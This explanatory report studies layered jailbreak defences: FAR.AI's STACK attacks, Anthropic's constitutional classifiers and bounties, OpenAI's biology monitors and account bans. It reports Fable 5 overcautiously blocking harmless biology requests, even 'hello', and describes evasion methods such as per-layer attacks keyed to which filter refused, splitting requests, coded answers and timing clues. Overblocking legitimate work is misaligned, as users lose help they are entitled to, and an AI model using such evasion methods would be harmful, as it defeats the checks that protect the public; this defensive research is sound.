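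Bunn proposed settling the dispute over guards by staging mock attacks on real sites instead of arguing from theory, since such attacks had already revealed weaknesses that nobody had noticed. Mock attacks can do the same for a stack of safeguards, provided that the attackers face the whole stack at once. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, 47% of harmful requests got past each of six safeguards in separate tests. When the attack targeted all six as a single system, it succeeded for 57% of requests.

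## Layered filters tested by attacks built for layers

Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks beat most published defences one at a time, write that adding more filters "does not resolve the underlying robustness problem". But they tested filters only against prompt injection. Two other teams have attacked layered defences meant to stop jailbreaks. In both cases the layers helped, but a persistent attacker still often got through.

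### FAR.AI's open pipeline

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built a layered system with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The team modelled it on Anthropic's classifiers and published the code so that others could study a kind of defence that companies keep private. A request passes through an input filter, then a model trained to refuse harmful requests, then an output filter (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*).

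The model was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The team tried several published safety classifiers as filters, including Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, but conventional attacks beat all of them. The best filter was Gemma 2, a general-purpose open model, prompted with a few examples. This surprised the researchers, because ShieldGemma is a version of Gemma 2 that Google had trained specifically for filtering.

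The most serious question set, ClearHarm, contains requests for help with weapons and leaves out questions with innocent uses. An answer counted as harmful only if a judge model gave it full marks for being both specific and convincing. Three conventional attacks, which made between 40 and 1,000 attempts at each request, had a 0% success rate on ClearHarm against the Gemma 2 pipeline. An attack the team fitted to each layer succeeded on 71% of requests. A version developed on a different pipeline and transferred to this one succeeded on 33%.

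Both of the higher figures need qualifying. The 71% comes from the most successful of four versions of the attack, which relied on knowing which layer had blocked each failed attempt. The 33% is meant to represent an attacker with no access to the target's parts, but the full paper, *STACK* (2025), acknowledges that the researchers saved time by choosing candidates based on checks against the target's individual filters. A real outsider would have had to choose by trying them on the whole system.

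Computing for the stronger attack cost about $1,000, and for the transferred one $30, not counting much trial and error. That is too much trouble for someone merely curious, but a small group with the right skills could manage it.

The team let every pipeline refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most products could tolerate. A company would have to make the same filters more lenient, so they would miss more attacks. But the harmless requests included some that models often refuse by mistake, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably have been lower.

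However, the filters were smaller than the model they protected, and the team didn't train them on large amounts of purpose-made data, which Anthropic does with its filters. The filters also checked each answer only once it was complete. McKenzie and colleagues expect that their transferred attack would have failed against a filter that checks the answer as the model writes it. Such a filter may still let through the start of a harmful answer before stopping the rest.

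### What a refusal gives away

The team's main advice is not to reveal which layer refused a request, because an attacker who knows can work on one layer at a time. Suppose a lock has three dials with 100 positions each. A thief needs at most 300 tries if each dial clicks when it is in the right place, but up to a million if nothing happens until all three are right. Hiding the layer would help much less against real attackers, because they don't search blindly and a single change of wording can affect several layers. The gap between 71% and 33% doesn't measure this benefit, because the two attacks also differed in budget and in the system used to develop them.

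Even without a label, a refusal's wording can reveal whether it came from a filter or the model, because a filter typically returns a stock message while a model words its refusals differently each time. McKenzie and colleagues suggest having the model write the filters' refusals as well.

Timing is another clue, because an input filter can refuse almost at once, while an output filter has to wait for an answer. The remedy is to put every request through every stage, even if the input filter has already flagged it, but the company then pays to process requests that it will refuse. Attackers have exploited the same kind of clue in cryptography, using the time a computer takes to carry out RSA encryption. Some clues may be impossible to remove. For example, if a filter cuts off an answer mid-sentence, the user can guess that the model didn't stop on its own.

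Hiding the source of a refusal also makes a product harder to use. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, shows that the company labels refusals that come from its classifiers and names the kind of policy involved, such as cybersecurity. Claude's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. A developer can use the label to send the request to another Claude model, clear the conversation or show the user a helpful message. These uses are good reasons to keep the label, particularly when the refusal was a mistake. As a compromise, the company could give the details only to developers whose identity it has checked.

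*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a defence that replies to the attacker with harmless text that sounds like a successful jailbreak, so that the attacker's program records a success and stops searching. A second model first checks that the text is convincing. Someone who tries to use the answer may discover that it is fake, and the method could mislead an honest user whose request looked suspicious. It seems best suited to automated attacks on topics that few people have an innocent reason to ask about.

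### Private filters

McKenzie and colleagues also advise companies to keep the filters they use in products distinct from public models. If a filter, or a close relative of it, is free to download, attackers can practise on it without limit and without the company seeing their attempts. Offering the same filter separately as a moderation service creates a similar risk. The company could train its filter on private data or start from a model it has never released. An attack developed on a public substitute would then be less likely to work on the company's filter.

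By this standard the Gemma 2 filter would be a poor choice for a product, however well it did against conventional attacks. Private filters have drawbacks too. Outside researchers can't easily look for their weaknesses, and secrecy alone gives limited protection, as the retest of MELON showed. A sensible approach would be to keep the filter private but give trusted testers full access.

### Testing the parts and testing the stack

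Conventional attacks succeeded 0% of the time against FAR.AI's pipeline, but an attack the team then designed for it succeeded 71% of the time. A developer who had run only the conventional attacks would have concluded that the pipeline was close to perfect. The gap is a strong reason to test a system as a whole, with attacks built to beat it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments on Vicuna-7B show that an extra layer can add little once the attacker targets the combination. None of the four pairs of safeguards they attacked did better than its stronger member alone. Attack success was 57% against their six-layer stack without Llama Guard, compared with 65% against the best single layer, but this was less than half the improvement expected from the separate tests.

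Adding those six layers to Llama Guard raised refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 83%, while attack success went from 3% to 2%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Testing the whole stack with one kind of attack isn't enough. Llama Guard let through 3% of the attacks from a search that recombines stock sentences, but 19% of those in which a language model rewrites the request. The second attack had about a thirtieth of the search budget, so more searching can't explain its higher success rate. Llama Guard's result varied more with the attack than any other layer's did, although it had looked like the one layer worth keeping.

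### Ten attempts at a two-layer defence

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) measured how much a second layer helps when the attacker can try again. Its defence protected two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, without retraining either.

The input layer combines Spotlighting, which marks the user's message as material to treat with caution, with SelfReminder's safety instructions. The output layer sends the answer back through the same model, without the conversation that produced it, to check whether it is harmful. If the model classifies the answer as harmful, a refusal replaces it. The check adds little delay because the model generates only a one-word verdict.

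In an earlier version, a classifier decided which prompts needed the input layer, so that harmless requests could skip it. The classifier wrongly cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues removed the classifier and applied both layers to every prompt. A safeguard that runs only when another one flags a prompt can't catch what the first one misses, so the two aren't really separate layers.

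The researchers first ran each defence on 300 fixed prompts from HarmBench. They then let another small model, Mistral-7B, write its own prompts, with up to ten attempts at each goal. The last column shows refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Model | Defence | Fixed prompts succeed | Ten-attempt attacker succeeds | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
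| Qwen | SelfReminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen | Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen | Both layers | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama | None | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama | SelfReminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama | Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama | Both layers | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

Six other defences, tested only on the fixed prompts, did worse than these, leaving attack success at 24% to 38% on Qwen and 12% to 16% on Llama.

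The layered defence had the lowest attack success in every comparison, though on Llama its lead over SelfReminder against the ten-attempt attacker could be due to chance. The fixed prompts were also a misleading test of the single defences. On Llama they showed no real difference between SelfReminder and Spotlighting, but the ten-attempt attacker beat Spotlighting almost twice as often as it beat SelfReminder.

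Bayoumi and colleagues credit the output check with nearly all of the stack's advantage over a single input defence. On Qwen's fixed prompts, 20.3% of attacks succeeded against Spotlighting alone. Adding SelfReminder lowered this only to 18.3%, and adding the output check lowered it to 9.7%. With no defence, 34.0% of attacks succeeded, so the two input defences together removed 15.7 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the output check. The results therefore support adding an output check before adding a second input defence, but they don't show that an output check could replace the input layer, because the researchers didn't test it alone.

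They attribute the small gain from the second input defence to both defences relying on the model to obey an added instruction. On Qwen, the ten-attempt attacker also beat SelfReminder on 73% of the goals it achieved against Spotlighting. If the defences failed independently, that figure would have been about 60%, because the attacker beat SelfReminder on 60% of all goals. The failures are therefore only moderately correlated.

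The output check also caused only 16 of the 49 mistaken refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. Most came from the input layer, so a lighter input layer with the same output check might give a better balance. Refusals of XSTest's harmful prompts hardly changed, which means the extra refusals were mainly of harmless requests.

### Does hiding the replies help?

In an experiment that bears on FAR.AI's advice, Bayoumi and colleagues also hid the replies for 100 of the goals on Qwen and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed. The attacker still achieved 41 goals against the layered defence, compared with 48 when it could read the replies. Against the undefended model, it achieved 70 without the replies and 72 with them. Most of the attacker's success therefore came from having more attempts, and the researchers conclude that making refusals less informative is unlikely to help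 much.

That conclusion is too broad. With only 100 goals, the test could easily miss a modest benefit, and a small model with ten attempts may be unable to learn much from a reply. FAR.AI's attack used a far longer search that depended on knowing which layer had refused. In Jain and colleagues' contests between much stronger models, attackers succeeded only when they could see their earlier failures. Hiding information probably does more against a skilled attacker than against one who relies on repetition. Limiting attempts would be more useful against an attacker who relies on repetition.

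### How much the layers were worth

Neither stack came close to making its system secure, so Nasr and colleagues' objection is correct on that question. But in both studies the layers made attacks less successful, even when the attacker had prepared for them. FAR.AI's best attack on the full pipeline did worse than a conventional attack on the same model without filters, partly because the changes needed to get past the filters made the attack less effective on the model itself. An attacker who has to get past several layers at once may have to compromise, although McKenzie and colleagues think a better-designed attack could reduce this problem.

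In Bayoumi and colleagues' tests, a few extra attempts could cancel the benefit of layering. On Qwen, an attacker with ten attempts beat the layered defence 45% of the time, more often than a single fixed prompt beat the undefended model (34%). The layers held up better on Llama, where the same two rates were 12% and 22%. The output check relies on the model's ability to recognise harm in its own answers, so the same design can be much weaker on one model than on another. A company can avoid that dependence by training separate filters for the dangers it cares about most.

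## Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic trains separate filters for the dangers it worries about most, and has revised them several times since it published *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. Each revision dealt with a weakness or drawback of the previous version. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic. Outsiders did much of the attacking, but the company chose the questions, set the rules and graded the answers.

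### From written rules to a trained filter

The "constitution" is a list of plain-English rules about what the model may and may not help with. For example, the rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's researchers consider the list of permitted topics essential for limiting mistaken refusals.

Anthropic uses language models to turn the rules into training data. A model with no refusal training writes requests on every topic in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model generates further attacks from descriptions of existing ones. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless requests and uses the collection to retrain language models as classifiers. If a new danger appears, the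 company can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

The input classifier blocks harmful requests and prompts that try to make the model encode its answer. After every token of the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The output classifier has to decide early because the user keeps any text that has already appeared.

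### The first red-teamers

Anthropic tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Of those invited, 183 took an active part. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a likely range of 3,242 to 7,417.

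None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions, though nine reports included answers to more than six. When Anthropic required answers to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, the best attacker got answers to only six questions, using several jailbreaks.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. To defend the goal, Anthropic's researchers assume that making a weapon takes many steps and that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every one is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The argument is weaker for an attacker who needs help with only one step.

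The prototype was also unusable as a product because it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding that report is fair in a test of the classifiers, but a real attacker could have exploited the error.

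To see what each layer contributed, the researchers ran a random tenth of the attackers' prompts through different versions of the system. With refusal training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Only 16% succeeded on a model with no safety training, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters. These figures therefore understate what refusal training does against more direct requests.

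A second version, which covered only chemical weapons, was far more practical. On a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The 4.4% was measured on a fixed set of prompts, although some had been designed to get past classifiers.

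### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a demonstration version for a week, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic later reported that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A second jailbreak was borderline universal, because its inventor had to supply parts of one answer and make changes for several other questions. HackerOne, which helped run the contest, adds in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the other two winners used several separate jailbreaks. The four shared $55,000.

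Participants broke the more practical system within a week, while the prototype had withstood two months of attempts. The comparison is loose, since the contests had different questions and participants, but it suggests that some of the prototype's strength came from refusing so many requests.

The demonstration was easier to attack than a real product in two ways. A grading program immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and used what it found to retrain them.

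Several successful attacks disguised the model's answer by encoding it or replacing dangerous terms with harmless ones. An output classifier that checks the answer without the request may not flag it as harmful.

### Judging the whole exchange

In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the paired classifiers. Attackers could split a harmful request and scatter the pieces through harmless text, so that the input classifier detected nothing suspicious. They could also have the model answer in terms that made sense only to someone who had read the request. Both methods made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a test of difficult science questions, but scored 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The difference between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance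 less.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which checks each part of the answer together with the request that led to it. A coded answer is easier to recognise beside the instructions for the code. This classifier cost 50% more to run than the original pair of classifiers because it used a larger model to check the answers.

### What two stages save

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. In the next version, a classifier that needs less compute checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

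If the first stage costs c1 per exchange, the second costs c2, and the first passes on a share f of the traffic, then

average cost per exchange = c1 + f × c2

In Anthropic's system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the two classifiers use 1 and 3 units per exchange, running the second on all of 10,000 exchanges would take 30,000 units. With two stages, the first takes 10,000 units and the second takes 1,000 × 3, for a total of 13,000. That saves 57%, and the first stage accounts for 77% of the total, the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. With a more efficient second-stage model and other engineering improvements, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

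The next step was to further reduce the computation needed for the first stage. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a linear probe could match the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model, with almost no extra computation. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's internal states by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for harmfulness. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a small separate model with 4 billion parameters.

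The 2026 system uses a probe as its first stage, which sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. In the example above, the second stage would use 550 × 3, or 1,650 units, and the probe almost none. The total is about an eighth of the 13,000 units for two separate classifiers, in line with the saving Cunningham and colleagues measured.

In this design, an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. Bayoumi and colleagues removed their screening classifier because of the same weakness. Anthropic reduces the risk by setting the first stage's threshold low. In the earlier two-stage version, the researchers set it so that the first classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks from the company's own red-teaming.

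### Errors that probes and classifiers don't share

After the probe flags an exchange, the system combines the probe's score with the stronger classifier's, rather than using the classifier's alone. The probe gets 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. This makes sense only if the probe detects things that the classifier misses.

Cunningham and colleagues compared three detectors: a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and another classifier about a third of that size. They tested them on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had sought help with weapons, using only red-teamers whose attempts had never served as training data. They set all three detectors to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so that none could look better simply by blocking more.

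They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation for each pair. Each detector ranks the exchanges from most to least suspicious. If d is the difference between the two ranks of an exchange, and n is the number of exchanges, then with no ties

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The result is 1 when two detectors put the exchanges in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The invented ranks below show how it works.

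| Exchange | Haiku classifier | Smaller classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The two classifiers' rankings differ by one place on four exchanges, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. For the Haiku classifier and the probe, the squared differences add up to 14 and the correlation is 0.3.

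In the real data too, the Haiku classifier agreed less with the probe than with the smaller classifier. This is surprising because the probe had learned from much the same examples, labelled by another of Anthropic's classifiers. The probe's use of the model's internal states seems to have made its outputs differ despite the shared training data.

However, rank correlation measures shared errors only indirectly. It covers all 7,000 exchanges, including those that every detector catches easily, and two detectors can rank most exchanges differently while missing the same dangerous few. A more direct test is whether combining detectors stops more attacks. The probe and the Haiku classifier together did much better than either alone, while adding the smaller classifier to the Haiku one helped only modestly. The probe was also more accurate than the smaller classifier, which may explain part of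 that difference. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for scoring, which inflates the results, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

The finding helps developers choose a second layer, because the probe needs the least extra compute and contributes the most. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a probe is harder to fool, because attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its answers. That is plausible, but the comparison of detectors used existing attacks, none of which were designed to beat the probe.

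### Four systems compared

Human red-teamers attacked the complete system, as they had its three predecessors. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Costs are relative to the original pair of classifiers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
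|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says its newest system uses computing equal to roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the January 2025 version.

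The improvement in security is harder to establish from so few successes. The three systems that judge the whole exchange had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original pair. If all the systems were equally secure, a gap this large in favour of the newer ones would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The newest system's single vulnerability is too little evidence to rank it above the other two. The 5% figure treats every attempt as equal, and Anthropic also changed half the questions and raised the prizes along the way, which makes the comparison less reliable.

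Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system. They found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, but no universal jailbreak. Bounty programme participants also failed to find a universal jailbreak that produced fully detailed answers from the previous two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a determined team would fail to find one.

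Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using the 0.38-point increase from January 2025 as the baseline. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% in the table, which Cunningham and colleagues found for their own version of the original classifiers. The previous two-stage system refused less often than the newest one.

### Wider coverage in Fable 5

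All of these tests concerned weapons of mass destruction. In June 2026 Anthropic extended its classifiers to a much broader range of subjects when it released one new model in two forms. According to its system card, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to selected partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November 2026 versions, with Mythos open to organisations that pass a vetting programme in cybersecurity or the life sciences.

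Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page, lists what the classifiers cover in late 2026:

- offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware
- much of the biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, including virology and toxicology
- a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI models
- attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning

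In the first three categories, a blocked request usually goes to a less capable Claude model, which answers if its own safeguards allow. A false positive then means a weaker answer instead of none, so Anthropic can block more requests. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. This makes failed attempts cost automated attackers money, but it also charges some people whose requests were harmless.

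### Blocked at "hello"

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with filters that were too broad. Its classifiers have what the company calls a safety margin, meaning they block many requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered a switch to another model "sometimes comically" broad. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Mike Famulare, a scientist who models diseases, said Fable 5 switched models at the start of nearly every session, including one in which the only message was "hello!".

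At first, Anthropic also hid the restrictions on AI development from users. After a backlash, it made them visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

In August the company rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted outside experts and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through, but Fable 5 still blocks too much for professional biologists to rely on it. The episode supports the original claim that written rules make a classifier easy to adjust, though this adjustment took several weeks. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches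 harmful requests, but it gives no attack success rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the company gave up, if any.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic widened the safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, according to the system card for Fable 5.1, released in September. Anthropic still expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, and had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

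### Known failures

The US government restricted exports of Fable 5 three days after its release. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to find software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on July 1.

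Anthropic considers the Amazon technique a minor jailbreak that reached into the safety margin but not the dangerous abilities behind it. In its own tests, much weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit. This is good reason to think the jailbreak gave attackers little new, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that while its product was off the market. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure doesn't predict how well the classifier would block other techniques.

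The dispute also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a scale on which a jailbreak that works every time can still score low. Each jailbreak is scored on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it.

Criminals have also got past Claude's safeguards. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a criminal sold a hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude models.

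The largest known failure involved no jailbreak. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing the company's own risk report, that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were switched off for conversations with its contractors for 11 months. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous users to want a weapon, but red-teaming the classifiers could never have revealed the gap, because they weren't running on those conversations. Finding it required checking which traffic passed through the classifiers.

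## OpenAI's biology safeguards and account-level enforcement

The tests of Anthropic's classifiers measured protection within a conversation. OpenAI has published more about protection across conversations, which involves reviewing the accounts behind suspicious requests and banning some of them. It described these measures in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT Agent, a model that browses the web and runs code for its user. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI rated the model "High" for biology, meaning it might help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI had no firm evidence that the model could do this and added the safeguards as a precaution.

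The design of OpenAI's biology safeguards depends on the assumption that an attacker would need the model's help over weeks or months. OpenAI reached this conclusion after working with outside experts to trace the steps by which someone might obtain and use a known respiratory virus. A single harmful answer would then matter less than continued access. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, OpenAI looks for patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question. But OpenAI's own account gives blocking the larger role, with bans as a backup.

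### From refusal to a ban

OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons. The model gives only general answers about "dual-use" biology, which could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon.

Next, a fast classifier checks whether the text is about biology. If it is, a slower model called the reasoning monitor assigns it a risk category, and the system blocks anything too dangerous. These checks cover the user's messages, the agent's tool use and its final answer.

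OpenAI also scans conversations for users who seem to be trying to make a weapon. Automated systems and biology experts review the accounts, and the company can ban the user or, in extreme cases, tell the police. OpenAI planned a version for vetted organisations that answers dual-use questions in detail but still refuses to help with weapons.

| Layer | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% of answers safe |
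| Refusal training | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% of answers safe |
| Topic classifier | A sample resembling all traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology |
| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases, some of which had beaten an earlier version | Caught 83.8% of harmful content |

If these rates applied to the same attacks and the layers failed independently, the classifier and monitor together would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, of what the model let through. The model failed on 12.1% of the red-teamers' prompts, so about 2.4% would get past all three. This is only an illustration, because each figure comes from a different test and a prompt that gets past the model may well get past the monitor too.

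About 35% of what the monitor flagged in that test was harmless enough to allow. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss fewer dangerous answers.

Outside testers found weaknesses. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided the content was allowed. FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the system and found three ways past some of the layers, but none past all of them. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. The UK AI Security Institute, which had more access, found seven universal attacks, and OpenAI patched them all.

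### The 2026 models

By September 2026 OpenAI had added activation probes. If a probe detects signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether to block it. OpenAI also says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together.

The model itself has become much harder to jailbreak. On a fixed set of high-risk biology attacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%, compared with 5.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison overstates the improvement, because OpenAI's attacking programs wrote the prompts to beat earlier models. However, half the prompts came from a program that OpenAI hadn't used in training, so the improvement isn't just memorisation.

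SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, even though they could see which stage had blocked each attempt.

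OpenAI also gave its latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, a High rating for biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Before the model's November release, SecureBio tested an early version with the biology classifiers switched off. That version rarely refused a task about evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Versions with all the production safeguards refused every time.

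Here one layer had failed, but the others compensated for it. Testing only the complete system would have missed the failure, and OpenAI would have released the product with one fewer working layer than it believed. Testers therefore need to attack the whole stack and also switch layers off to check whether each one still works.

### What repeated attempts give away

An attack that needs many tries leaves a record of its failures. In the earlier example of a system that stops 999 tries in 1,000, an attacker with 1,000 tries had about a 63% chance of success. If the company notices every failure and closes the account after the third one, the chance falls to 0.3%. To get back to 63%, the attacker would need more than 300 accounts.

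Persistence helps attackers against current models too. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that researchers at Cisco, a networking company, attacked 15 commercial models. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% across the models with a single prompt, and from 7.9% to 88.3% when the attacker could continue the conversation.

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, measured how much a limit on failures might help. Their company, Lakera, runs an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a password. In late 2024 they randomly assigned 15,000 players to different models and versions of the game, and collected about 280,000 prompts. The defences were a check for certain words, a second model that looked for malicious behaviour, and a strongly worded instruction to the model. Players who reached the final level had beaten each defence separately, but in every version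 of the game fewer than 7% of them beat all three together.

The researchers then looked only at attacks that none of the defences had caught. Many of these came after failed attempts that the defences had flagged. If the game had ended a player's session after three flags, it would have stopped 75% of the undetected attacks, because the player would have been cut off before sending the successful prompt.

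This is good evidence that session history contains useful information, but 75% is probably too high for a real product. The players had no reason to avoid being flagged, while someone who knew about the limit would be more careful. A password game also has a narrower goal than most jailbreaks, and a blocked attacker can often start again under another name.

The rule also shuts out honest users. If a filter wrongly flags each harmless message with probability q, independently, the chance of at least three flags in m messages is

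1 − (1 − q)^m − m × q × (1 − q)^(m − 1) − (m × (m − 1) ÷ 2) × q² × (1 − q)^(m − 2)

For a session of 20 messages, this is about 0.1% if q is 1%, but 32% if q is 10%. A limit that most people would never notice could therefore lock out a third of those whose work sounds dangerous. Pfister and colleagues recommend choosing the limit by weighing both effects on an application's own users.

### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

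Some attackers avoid triggering a filter by dividing a project into individually harmless requests. Banks have a similar problem with criminals who split a large sum into deposits too small to report, a scheme the bank sees only when it adds them up. OpenAI's threat model for cybersecurity likewise includes users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products.

In 2025 OpenAI considered this a low risk in biology, because novices had gained little from ChatGPT Agent in an experiment. Contractors with no background in biology answered questions about making anthrax or abrin, a plant poison, with and without the agent. With the agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for abrin and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for anthrax. But each quiz lasted an hour, and OpenAI designed the study to detect only large effects. The results are therefore weak evidence about someone who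 collects pieces of information for months, which is how OpenAI expects a real attacker to work.

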